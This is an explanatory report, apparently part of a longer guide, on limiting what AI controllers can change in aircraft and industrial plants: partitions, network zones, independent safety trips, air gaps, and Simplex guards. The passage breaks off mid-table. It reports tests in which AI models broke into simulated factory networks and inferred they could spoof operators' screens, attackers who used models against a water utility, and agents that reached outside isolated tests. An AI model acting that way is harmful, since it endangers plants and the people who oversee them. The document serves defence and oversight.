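*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes putting the RapidEdge software of Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, on seL4. An operator gives RapidEdge a goal, and it plans the actions of several drones and issues commands for airspeed, bank angle and vertical speed. It therefore has much more authority than the camera software on the Little Bird.

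The team ran RapidEdge without modification in a Linux virtual machine on seL4. They connected the real computer to a simulation of the aircraft, and the software completed a surveillance mission, flying as it had in an earlier flight demonstration. This is encouraging for AI because developers could put an existing system in a verified partition without rewriting it. A system that needed a graphics processor would be harder to contain, because its designers would also have to restrict which memory that processor could access.

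The team ran only one part of the software on seL4 and left the rest in the simulation, because RapidEdge needs several cores to run fast enough and seL4's support for them was still under development in September 2025. DARPA acknowledges that formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind seL4, can require a high level of expertise and are hard for ordinary software developers to learn. The Collins work belongs to PROVERS, a DARPA programme that is developing tools for people without that background.

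In the 2025 demonstration, seL4 could restrict where RapidEdge sent its commands, but the team had not yet added a component to check whether those commands were safe. Cofer plans to add a network guard and a behaviour monitor in later phases.

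## How do industrial plants limit what a controller can change?

On the Little Bird, a verified kernel restricted what each program on the mission computer could affect. Many industrial controllers are too old or too simple to run such a kernel, so plants limit access mainly through network layout and each controller's settings. They also keep a separate safety system in case those limits fail.

### The levels of a plant network

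Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment by how close it is to the physical process. The table shows where the reactor's equipment fits in the model and lists AI uses from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA and ASD's ACSC published with seven other agencies.

| Level | Contents | At the reactor | Possible uses of AI |
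|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Temperature sensor, cooling valve | None directly, but the data can train a model |
| 1 | Local controllers | The computer that runs the valve rule | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operators' screens and alarms | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Archive of past readings | Maintenance predictions, advice to operators |
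| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Orders, accounts, email | Language models and agents that plan work or analyse exported data |

Each level normally exchanges data only with its neighbours, and plants usually put a buffer network between levels 3 and 4 so that no office computer connects directly to a controller. If an agent on the business network sent a wrong command to the cooling valve, the command would have to cross the buffer, the site network and the operators' network, and the plant could block it at any of those boundaries.

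Real plants have connections that bypass the boundaries between levels. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report from the industrial security company Dragos, describes engineers at many sites logging in to plant equipment from their office computers. AI may add more of these connections, because some devices with built-in AI may need internet access to work, according to CISA. A level 1 controller that exchanges data with its manufacturer's servers bypasses every boundary above it.

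A device's level doesn't determine how much it can change, either. The pump-wear predictor is at level 3, but if its account can edit controller programs, it has far more write access than a frozen network at level 1 that can only move one valve.

### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, the main international series of security standards for industrial control systems, divides a plant more finely into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and connects them through controlled links called conduits. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, explains the principle that the plant allows only explicitly approved communication.

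The reactor could have one zone for the ordinary controller and the operators' screens, another for the trip and a third for the AI. One conduit would carry readings to the AI, and another would carry back only one number, the set point it requests. The trip could report its status to the operators, but no conduit would carry commands to it. If the AI tried to raise the trip's threshold, a firewall would drop the message, even if someone had mistakenly given the AI's account permission to change it.

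The standard grades a zone's protection from security level 1, which guards against casual or accidental misuse, to level 4, which guards against skilled attackers with extensive resources. Operators who connect an agent to a plant's network therefore have to decide how skilled an attacker it would be if it misused its access. Level 1 would probably be too weak, given how well recent models did in AISI's simulated attacks.

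A wrong setting or an overly permissive rule can also undo the isolation between zones, as five US agencies and departments warn in CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026).

### Why the safety system should be independent

IEC 61511, the safety-system standard for the process industries, calls for ordinary control and the safety system to be separate enough that a control fault can't compromise the protection. A plant generally may not use the same device for both if its failure would create a danger and disable the protection against it. The standard allows an exception if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

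Independence is especially useful with an AI because nobody has to predict how the AI will fail. The reactor's trip acts whether the AI, the conventional controller or an operator overheated the vessel. Any part that the trip shares with the controller weakens this protection and makes the earlier calculation for the layers of protection too optimistic.

| Shared part | What a single fault can do |
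|---|---|
| Sensor | A reading stuck at 178 °C makes the controller close the cooling valve and keeps the trip from acting |
| Valve | A jammed cooling valve overheats the vessel, and the trip can't open it either |
| Engineering workstation | One account can change both the valve rule and the trip's threshold |
| Power supply | One electrical fault stops the controller and the trip |
| Network | An AI or an intruder that reaches the controller can also reach the trip |

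Designers can largely solve the power problem by choosing valves that move to the safe position when the electricity fails. For example, electricity would hold the emergency water valve shut, and a spring would open it during a power cut. The risk from a shared workstation is harder to notice because the workstation causes no trouble while its users are all careful and honest.

Many plants still let their control and safety systems share parts. According to Dragos, they often put both on one network, which saves wiring and lets operators see safety data on their ordinary screens. In some plants, the two systems also exchange sensor data in both directions.

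A plant can install a firewall that lets safety data out but blocks attempts to change the safety system. Engineers then have to walk to a workstation behind the firewall to edit the safety program, but they should seldom need to. A data diode is stricter because it physically lets data flow in only one direction. If the safety network is completely separate, the ordinary control system can't compare its own temperature readings with those from the safety sensors. Such comparisons are a good way to discover that a sensor has drifted.

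### Least-privilege settings for the reactor

Suppose the plant lets an AI adjust the reactor's set point to save cooling water. The plant could limit the AI's access with the following settings, whose figures are illustrative.

| Setting | At the reactor | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only copy of the data | The AI reads a separate database that the plant updates every second | The AI slows the controller with requests, or changes it through the connection it uses for reading |
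| Limits on the set point | The controller rejects targets outside 175–185 °C | The AI requests 244 °C |
| Limit on the rate of change | The target moves by at most 1 °C per minute | The AI swings the valve back and forth |
| Time limit | The controller returns to 180 °C after five minutes without a message from the AI | A crashed AI's last request stays in force |
| No access to calibration or safety logic | The AI's account lacks the permission, and no conduit leads to the trip | The AI makes the sensor read low or raises the trip's threshold |
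| Physical key switch | A technician has to turn a key at the controller before anyone can change its program | An AI or an intruder rewrites the valve rule over the network |
| Separate, logged identity | The plant records every request under the AI's own account | Investigators mistake the AI's changes for an operator's |

The rate limit is necessary because an AI can do damage by switching rapidly between permitted values. With the vessel at 180 °C, the simple valve rule gives an opening of 65% for a target of 175 °C and 15% for a target of 185 °C. If the AI alternated between these targets every second, the controller would keep moving the valve between 15% and 65%, which would wear out the valve and disturb the water supply to the second reactor. With the rate limit, the target takes ten minutes to go from 175 to 185 °C, and the changing target moves the valve by only five percentage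 points a minute.

A rate limit also delays useful changes, such as lowering the target when the vessel is getting too hot. The plant could let the target fall faster than it rises, but the sudden demand for cooling water could still leave too little for the second reactor.

Separate limits on each setting can still allow dangerous combinations. A target of 185 °C might be safe at the normal feed rate but unsafe at the highest permitted one, because a larger amount of chemicals would be giving off heat. If the AI controls both settings, engineers need a rule that lowers the temperature limit as the feed rate rises.

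Permissions are harder to enforce than numerical limits. According to CISA, most operational networks have no authentication, so an older controller may be unable to tell the AI's commands from an operator's. A gateway in front of the controller can check who sent each command and, if it came from the AI, forward it only if it is a set-point request. Where the equipment supports it, engineers can also set read and write permissions for individual values, so that the AI can change the target temperature but only read the sensor's calibration.

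The AI's separate account matters because operators in some plants share one account. If the AI used it too, the log would show that someone raised the target at 3 a.m., but not whether it was the AI. A separate account also lets the operators cut off the AI without locking themselves out.

Limits can be dangerous if they apply to everyone. CISA calls emergency access non-negotiable because overly strict controls can endanger a plant. If engineers set a minimum target of 175 °C for the AI, an operator should still be able to lower the target to 160 °C in an emergency.

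### The Triton attack of 2017

In June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attack, which did not involve AI, is the best-known case of someone gaining write access to a safety system. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how the attackers moved through the office and plant networks into the safety system and took control of its controllers. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian government research institute.

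The controllers, Triconex models from Schneider Electric, were designed to shut the plant down in an emergency. Each had three processors that ran the same program and voted on the result, so two working processors could outvote a broken one. Voting can't correct a harmful program if all three processors run it.

The plant shut itself down before the attackers could use their full control. According to the FBI, bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several safety controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the controllers shut down because a check between redundant processors failed, according to FireEye, the security company that investigated. FireEye had moderate confidence that the attackers caused the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to do physical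 damage.

The design of the controllers therefore helped, but so did the attackers' mistakes. A more careful change to the safety program might have gone unnoticed until the plant next needed an emergency shutdown. At the reactor, a disabled trip would make an ordinary cooling upset 100 times more likely to cause an accident, and the operators' screens would show no sign of the problem.

The plant also missed an early warning. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reports that the June attack affected one controller and the August attack six, according to Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the August shutdown. After the June shutdown, the plant checked for mechanical and engineering problems but not security problems, decided that the equipment had malfunctioned, and restarted. Each outage lasted about a week. Gutmanis said the network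 was designed to be secure, but staff had poorly configured the boundary between the office and plant networks. A plant with an AI could make the same mistake if it investigated an unexplained trip without checking what the AI had recently changed.

The key switch might have prevented the attack, but Dragos found that the controller's key was in the "program" position while the plant was running. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from the US government's industrial security team, confirms that the malware could install itself only with the key in this position. Once installed, the malware worked in any key position, according to an ICS-CERT analysis quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2018), so turning the key back afterwards would not have removed the attackers' access.

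A key switch is a good defence against an AI because no network command can turn it, as long as staff return the key to "run". An agent could still persuade a technician to turn it. The FBI recommends that operators' screens show an alarm whenever the key is in "program" and that plants regularly check who has the keys. Without the alarm, a key left in "program" may go unnoticed for months, since the process runs normally in either position.

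In its early analysis, Dragos considered a forced shutdown much more likely than physical damage. To cause damage, attackers would need detailed knowledge of the process and a hazard that no other physical protection covered, and they probably couldn't get that knowledge by spying on the network alone. This is less reassuring about an AI that runs the process than about outside attackers, because a learned controller may already have a good model of how the vessel responds to cooling, and an agent may have access to the plant's engineering documents.

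### The guidance of December 2025

CISA and its partners advise pushing data out of the plant to the AI, preferably through one-way transfers. This suits the pump-wear predictor, which needs no standing connection into the plant. An intruder who took over the predictor would have no path from it to the controller.

However, an AI that adjusts the set point needs inbound access. The guidance doesn't forbid this, but it advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. If an AI changes the control logic itself, CISA recommends safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or points at which a person must step in.

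The guidance also calls for a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds that define when the AI's performance is no longer good enough. Falling back is easy if the AI only adjusts the set point, because the conventional controller is already running the valve and can stop using the AI's set point and return to 180 °C.

Falling back to the conventional controller is harder if the AI moves the valve directly. Suppose the AI holds the vessel at 178 °C for 30 minutes while the conventional controller runs in the background with a target of 180 °C. As in the frozen-sensor example, this controller subtracts one percentage point a minute for each degree below target. After 30 minutes it has subtracted 60 points from an opening of 30%, so if the AI fails, the controller takes over and shuts the valve completely. If the vessel then heated up quickly, the valve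 would be only about 30% open at 190 °C, instead of the 90% that the simple rule gives.

Engineers call this problem windup. The standard fix is to make the idle controller track the valve's actual position, so that it starts from there when it takes over. Engineers also have to test the switchover with the AI running, because the conventional controller may work well alone and still take over badly.

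NSA (2025), a partner in the guidance, summarises the advice as adding AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. The guidance gives no general figures for how narrow the AI's limits should be or how quickly a plant should fall back, so each plant must set these for its own process. The agencies state that the guidance imposes no requirements and does not override existing legal obligations.

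### Zero trust in a plant

CISA's April 2026 guide applies zero trust to operational technology. Under this approach, a plant doesn't trust a user or device just because it is inside the network. The plant assumes an intruder may have got in, and keeps checking who is asking for access and whether they need it.

Much of the guide applies to an AI's account, although it doesn't discuss AI. CISA recommends separating control systems from safety systems and granting powerful permissions only for as long as someone needs them. An AI that helps with an annual recalibration could have access to the sensor's settings for just an hour. CISA also recommends requiring a second proof of identity before anyone changes the program of a critical controller. Plants often use physical presence as the second proof, for example by requiring someone to turn a key switch.

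The guide also describes a formal review for every change to a plant. Engineering, safety, operations and maintenance specialists assess the change, a manager authorises it, and staff make a full backup before and after it. New weights for an AI should probably go through the same review as a new program. A controller that keeps learning keeps changing its weights, so the plant would have to freeze them or accept changes that nobody has reviewed.

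Zero-trust security, like a partition on an aircraft's computer, doesn't check whether an authorised command is sensible. The plant therefore still needs limits in the controller and an automatic shutdown system that is independent of it.

In October 2026, NSA published its own zero trust guidance for operational technology in defence and national security. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that NSA believes AI in these systems introduces new risks and opportunities for disruption. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the announcement set no deadline for plants to act.

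### Does IEC 62443 already cover embedded AI?

Reynolds argues that a plant that follows IEC 62443 should have "little risk from embedded AI", because the plant can block any AI that tries to communicate outside its zone. In the same Food Engineering article, Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers, says that AI doesn't fundamentally change how plants should manage cybersecurity. But CISA and its partners write that adding an AI to a plant network "inevitably generates new failure states", which operators have to include in their safety and emergency procedures.

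These positions partly concern different failures.

| Failure | Do zones and conduits prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Built-in AI sends plant data to its manufacturer | Yes, if no conduit allows it |
| An intruder reaches the AI from the office network | Usually, if the firewalls have the right settings |
| The AI changes the trip's threshold | Yes, if the trip has its own zone |
| AI inside the controller shuts the cooling valve | No, because the command never leaves the zone |
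| The AI becomes less accurate as the process changes | No |
| Operators lose the skill to run the reactor by hand | No |

Food Engineering also cites a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The 97% figure doesn't establish that ordinary access control is the main problem, or how much such controls reduce the risk, because the article doesn't report how many of the other organisations lacked them too. The breaches also happened in business systems, where a wrong command doesn't open or close a valve.

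Reynolds is probably right about AI that leaks data or tries to reach equipment outside its zone. His claim is much weaker for an AI authorised to control the process, because IEC 62443 is a security standard and a wrong command from an authorised AI doesn't breach security. AI standards don't fill this gap yet. CISA notes that they mostly address office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards plants require.

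If the AI and the trip at 195 °C share no parts, the trip already covers most of the ways the AI could overheat the vessel, so plants don't need a new protection for every new failure state. They do need new protections against failures that weaken the human layers of protection, such as false alarms and lost skills, because neither the trip nor a firewall can prevent them.

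## What does an air gap stop, and what still crosses it?

A firewall keeps an AI away from the reactor's trip system only while the firewall's rules are correct. A plant can remove that weakness by having no connection, or by using one whose hardware can carry data in only one direction.

| Barrier | What can leave by network | What can enter by network | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Nothing | Nothing | Someone adds a cable, a modem or a wireless link |
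| Data diode facing outward | Any data | Nothing | Someone adds a second connection |
| Firewall | Whatever its rules allow | Whatever its rules allow | A wrong rule, a stolen password or a flaw in its software |

A typical data diode has a light source at the plant's end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other end. The plant's end has no detector, so no signal can come back. A firewall can't guarantee this, because even if it lets only the plant start a connection, the replies have to travel back in.

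The lack of replies also makes lost data harder to recover. On an ordinary network, the receiver confirms what it has received and the sender repeats the rest. A plant behind a diode gets no confirmation, so it may send everything twice. If one message in 1,000 is lost at random, both copies are lost about once in a million. But if the receiving computer is off for an hour, both copies of every reading sent in that hour are lost, which is another common-cause failure.

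A plant can also install a diode facing inward, which lets updates in but no data out. This protects the plant's secrets but not the reactor, because a harmful update gets in as easily as a good one.

An air gap stops attackers who rely on reaching the plant over the internet. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* cites a count by Cato Networks, a security company, of more than 235,000 automated attempts to read data from industrial devices at 14,426 addresses between September and November 2025. An air gap would also stop an agent on the business network from sending a command to the cooling valve. It doesn't prevent faults that start inside the plant, such as errors made by a frozen neural network that controls the valve.

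### What people carry across

Every plant needs repairs, new parts and information from outside, so people regularly carry things across the gap.

| What crosses | Example at the reactor | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Removable media | A technician copies the temperature log to a USB stick, then brings the stick back | Scan every stick on a separate computer |
| Maintenance laptop | A contractor recalibrates the sensor with a laptop that was at another factory yesterday | Lend the contractor a laptop that never leaves the plant |
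| New equipment | A replacement controller arrives with a built-in mobile modem | Inspect it and remove the modem before installation |
| Software update | The manufacturer supplies a new version of the valve program | Test it on a spare controller first |
| People | An operator reads an outside AI's advice on a phone and types in a new target | Have the controller enforce limits on the target |

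Manufacturers often sign their updates digitally, which lets a plant confirm who issued an update and that nobody has altered it since. A signature is not evidence that the update is safe, because the manufacturer itself can issue a faulty update, as CrowdStrike did.

An air gap doesn't stop an operator from consulting the AI on a phone and typing in whatever it recommends, which gives the AI control of the set point. This route is easy to overlook because no device crosses the gap.

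Air gaps can also disappear over time. The consulting firm Booz Allen argues in *OT Cybersecurity for Business* that factory modernisation projects are removing the barriers around plants that used to be air-gapped. Operators should therefore search for unknown connections instead of relying on the network diagram, especially since AI agents have already reached outside systems from tests that were meant to be isolated.

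### Stuxnet

The best-known case of an attack across an air gap is Stuxnet, a self-spreading program that researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin at high speed to separate two forms of uranium. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, but Stuxnet could spread on USB sticks and probably got in with equipment that a contractor or employee carried. No government has officially admitted responsibility, but most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

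Inside Natanz, Stuxnet made centrifuges run at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal values. The reactor's frozen temperature reading has the same two effects, causing damage and hiding it from the operators. Analysts estimate that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. It also spread well beyond Natanz and infected around 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran.

Stuxnet crossed the air gap, but the gap still made the attack much harder. Its makers couldn't direct it once it was inside, so they had to know in advance which equipment the plant used and how to damage it. An agent that a plant installs behind its own gap doesn't need this knowledge in advance, because it can examine the equipment and adapt as it goes.

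More recent attacks have shown operators false readings, as Stuxnet did. Help Net Security reports that since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe has links to Iran has reached industrial controllers in American water, energy and government facilities, and that some operators saw values the attackers had chosen. Those controllers were exposed to the internet, so an air gap would have blocked that route.

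### Updating an AI behind a gap

The reactor's simple valve rule could run for years without an update. A learned system may need more attention because it fits the plant as it was when engineers recorded the training data. CISA and its partners list model drift among the significant risks of AI in operational technology.

How much drift matters depends on what the AI does. Suppose scale builds up in the cooling jacket over a year and makes the water 12% less effective. The valve now has to be 45.5% open (40 / 0.88) instead of 40% to remove the same heat. A frozen network that has learned the simple rule opens the valve by five percentage points for each degree above target, so the vessel settles at about 181.1 °C. The error is small because the network keeps responding to the measured temperature.

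The pump-wear predictor has no such correction. If the plant installs a different type of pump, the predictions could be wrong from the first day, and the operators might not find out until the pump fails. The predictor therefore needs fresh data more urgently than the controller, although it has less authority.

To update a neural network behind an air gap, engineers could export recent readings through a data diode, retrain the network outside, and test the new weights on recorded batches. They would then calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights file, a short number that changes if anything in the file changes. A technician would carry the file in and check that the fingerprint still matched. The new version could run beside the old one for several batches, without access to the valve, so that engineers could compare the two before switching over.

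An AI model is rarely too large to carry across an air gap, since even a language model with 8 billion weights fits on a USB stick. Testing each update is harder, and each one could carry something harmful across.

A malware scanner can't tell whether a network was trained well or badly, because its weights are just numbers either way. Someone could therefore do damage without sending any malware across the gap. Help Net Security describes fast16, a sabotage program with parts that date from 2005, which corrupted the results of engineering simulations and gave the engineers no sign that anything was wrong. If a similar program corrupted the simulation that trains the reactor's controller, the fingerprint would match, the scan would find nothing, and the technician would carry a badly trained controller across the gap. Tests on real recorded batches would have a much better chance of catching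 the fault.

Many AI products stay connected to the vendor's cloud, which avoids this work. The most capable language models generally run only on servers their developers control, so a plant that wants a language-model agent behind an air gap usually has to use an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for others to run.

### Three arrangements for the reactor

| | Model outside, one-way data | Frozen model inside | Connected model inside |
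|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | A diode sends readings to a model elsewhere | The model has no outside link, and people carry in updates | The model exchanges data with its vendor |
| Suitable use | Predicting pump wear | Adjusting the set point within limits | Tasks that need a large cloud model |
| What the plant gives up | Automatic control | Quick updates and remote support | The air gap |
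| Main remaining risks | Bad advice, stolen plant data | Drift, a bad file that someone carries in | An intruder or a bad update that arrives through the vendor |

The pump-wear predictor doesn't need to send commands, so the outside model is the best choice for it. Developers can update that model every day, and its main practical limitation is that it can't request a missing reading.

An AI that adjusts the set point has to send a value into the plant, so it is better to run a frozen model inside the plant. The plant can add an outward data diode so that engineers elsewhere can watch for drift, but they still can't fix a problem remotely. If the AI starts to perform badly at night, someone on site has to switch it off and return the set point to 180 °C.

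A connected model gets updates and support immediately, but if the vendor serves 50 plants, one faulty update can reach all 50 on the same night. The damage at the reactor would be limited if the controller rejected targets outside 175–185 °C and the trip had no connection to the AI. Even then, an intruder could use the AI's computer to reach other equipment. A frozen model could probably achieve most of the savings in cooling water, so those savings would have to be large to justify the risk of a connection.

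### Booz Allen's tests of October 2026

Booz Allen tested how far AI models could get in attacking a laboratory that imitated a factory, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. The laboratory had hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robot arm. It was isolated from the outside world, but data could pass between the network zones inside it. The results are therefore evidence about firewalls and network zones, not about air gaps.

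The models met all eight objectives. The most widely reported figure comes from one run, which took just over 16 minutes to get from a breach of the network's perimeter to the industrial control network (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). In a separate test, a model found the robot arm and moved it within minutes.

One gateway, which connected the operators' software to the equipment, already had live, authenticated sessions with 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Controlling the gateway therefore gave the model a route to all 14. The model took over a control-room display and concluded that it could also send commands while making the screens show false values. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model only inferred this ability, and the test did not show that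 false values had deceived a real operator.

A gateway like this could undo much of the reactor's protection. If one computer had open sessions with the ordinary controller, the trip and the second reactor, an AI that gained control of that computer wouldn't need to get past the firewalls between those systems. The plant can prevent this by giving the gateway no session with the trip and read-only access to anything it doesn't have to command.

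Firewalls, network zones and security software on individual computers slowed the models, blocked some actions or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop. In one run, a local-control setting, similar to the key switch on the reactor's controller, prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. But the models often found another method or route after a defence blocked them.

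InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the agents became harder to detect once they used the equipment's normal commands and trusted connections. Booz Allen therefore recommends monitoring changes to controllers, as well as dividing networks more strictly and replacing default passwords. It also advises plants to keep tested backups of controller programs and settings, and to practise restoring them.

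### How much weight the tests deserve

In the tests, human operators had to approve every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect, so the models did not carry out the attacks entirely on their own. Help Net Security reports that operators gave the models only the boundaries of the network at the start, while InfoCom mentions general directions as well. Both report that the models had no engineering documents.

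Booz Allen did not name the two models it used, which makes the work hard to repeat. It also built the plant, chose the objectives and sells security services for operational technology. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026), an article in Booz Allen's own magazine, had already urged a shift to zero trust in such systems. The results may still be correct, but a company that sells these services has little reason to choose objectives that its models would fail. Even if the eight objectives had been a random sample, succeeding at all of them would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 69%, at 95% confidence.

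The 16 minutes also depended on the network. In AISI's test on a hardened office network, GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours, almost 60 times as long, and $168 of computing, according to Help Net Security. The two tests had different goals and may have used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that good defences can still give a plant a working day to respond.

Booz Allen calls its findings preliminary, and independent tests would be more useful than further argument about them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and other operational technology. Such tests might be run there.

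### Does sabotage still require knowledge of the plant?

An attacker can move a robot arm much more easily than cause a particular kind of damage. The security company Kaspersky reviewed roughly 40 attacks on industrial organisations from the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary data theft or extortion. A few reached machinery, and how much damage those did depended mainly on whether the attackers understood the equipment, according to Help Net Security.

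At an Israeli food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. By contrast, ZionSiphon, a program aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, deleted itself because of a coding mistake. Its developers also had not finished the part meant to cause physical harm.

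Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Claude and GPT models while breaking into nine government organisations in Mexico, including the water utility for the Monterrey area. The attacker was looking for data to steal until Claude identified a gateway to the utility's industrial equipment as a valuable target. The attacker then told Claude to attack the gateway, but the utility's well-chosen passwords stopped the attempt. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had compromised the operational systems, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

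Claude told the attacker which system mattered, but it didn't invent a new kind of attack. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an earlier analysis from Georgetown University's CSET, predicted that machine learning would help advanced attackers on industrial systems without making less skilled ones more capable. This case is only weak evidence against that prediction, since recognising a gateway takes much less knowledge than damaging a water system.

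TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt a known attack from one industrial controller to another. The attack worked, but the AI still needed a lot of expert help. The last stage cost more than $500, and an attempt to go further left the controller permanently unusable. The researchers concluded that most criminals would prefer easier methods, but TechRadar objects that a government could easily afford $500. Even a failed attack that ruins the controller could leave the reactor's cooling valve stuck.

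A larger study by Frenos, another security company, asked ten models for attack plans against simulated water and power systems. The three best produced viable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* gives full success rates of 17.9% to 31.9% for the same three. The researchers supplied the information the models worked from, and the plans sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access the models didn't have. The study did not show that the models could find targets or carry out the plans without human direction.

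Attackers need less knowledge if they only want to disrupt a plant. Help Net Security reports that in about six months of 2026, attackers caused pressure loss and flooding at water utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI, but they suggest that a plant shouldn't rely on attackers' ignorance for protection.

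Kaspersky expects the shortage of knowledge to ease because industrial companies are giving public AI models their engineering problems, and attackers may eventually benefit from what accumulates there. That forecast points to a risk of sending plant data to an outside model. A diode prevents anyone from using the model to reach the reactor over the network, but they could still steal years of readings that show how the vessel behaves when its cooling falls short. The pump-wear predictor needs the pump's vibration, flow and power use, so the plant can keep the reactor's temperatures, recipes and trip settings on its own side of the gap.

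## Can a simple guard or a human operator overrule the AI in time?

Keeping intruders out of the plant's network doesn't help if the AI controlling the cooling valve moves it the wrong way. The valve has to follow the AI's commands most of the time, so the plant needs a way to catch the few that would lead to an accident. Whether an operator can do this, or only an automatic guard can, depends mostly on how many seconds there are to intervene.

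### The Simplex design

The best-known design for an automatic guard is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed with colleagues in the 1990s. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) proposed an early version for industry in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. Sha later called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explained it with a system that sorts lists. A new program that hasn't been proved correct sorts the list first, and the system checks the result. If the result is wrong, the system sorts the list again with a slow method that is simple enough to verify, so the final list is correct however bad the new program is.

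At the reactor, the AI would be the complex, unproven controller. The plant would add a simple controller that engineers have verified, such as one that stops the feed and opens the cooling valve fully. A monitor would check the vessel's temperature and the AI's latest command, and a switch would give control of the valve to the simple controller if the command could lead to danger. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version in which the switch also returns control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable.

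Engineers have to verify the simple controller, the monitor and the switch, but not the AI. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that this verification stays valid when the main controller changes. That would help developers who retrain their network every month.

Runtime assurance is the broader term for mechanisms that check an unverified controller's commands while the system runs and replace or modify unsafe ones. ASTM International, a standards organisation, published its first runtime assurance standard, F3269, for unmanned aircraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the standard discusses designs with several recovery controllers, such as one that avoids the ground and another that avoids no-fly zones. A second version allowed for guards that adjust a command instead of switching controllers.

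For the same money, a plant would probably do better to buy a simple guard than a second AI with a different design. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarises a 2001 paper in which Sha argues that reliability depends less on diverse versions than on a simple, reliable core.

Even with a guard, the AI has to be reasonably good. If it gave three dangerous commands a year and the guard missed one in 100, a dangerous command would get through about once every 33 years. Hobbs and colleagues likewise describe runtime assurance as supplementing confidence in the main controller, not replacing it.

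### When is it too late to switch?

A computer can discard a badly sorted list and start again, but ten seconds of heating in a plant can't be undone, so the guard has to act while the simple controller can still prevent the accident.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit. A smaller set of these states is recoverable, meaning that the simple controller can start from any of them and keep the system within that set.

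A car approaching a wall shows the difference. If its brakes can slow it by a metres per second every second, a car travelling at speed v can stop only if its distance d from the wall satisfies

d ≥ v² / (2a)

With a = 8 and a speed of 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres to stop. At 15 metres from the wall, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it will hit the wall even if the guard brakes fully. A guard that waited until the distance reached zero could not prevent the collision.

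The monitor also checks the car only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel 2 metres between checks, so the guard should brake at 27 metres or more. Designers commonly add this kind of margin, based on the fastest possible change and the time between checks.

The recoverable set depends on the simple controller as well as the machine. Better brakes would let the car get closer to the wall, and faster cooling would let the reactor run closer to its limit. Engineers can calculate the set in advance, or the guard can repeatedly simulate a recovery from the current state while the system runs. Simulation works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, but longer predictions are more sensitive to noise.

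### The barrier condition

A guard that switches between two controllers can do so abruptly. It may also switch back and forth near the boundary, which wears out the valve. One remedy is to have the guard keep control until the system meets a separate condition, such as a temperature well below the limit. Another is to use a filter that changes the AI's command only as much as safety requires.

Such filters use a barrier condition. Let h be the margin to the limit, so that h = 200 − T for a vessel at temperature T with a limit of 200 °C. The condition is

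dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant that engineers choose. It allows the margin to shrink, but never faster than a fixed proportion of what is left. When no margin is left, it must not shrink at all.

With α = 0.1 per second, the condition allows these heating rates:

| Temperature | Margin left | Fastest heating allowed |
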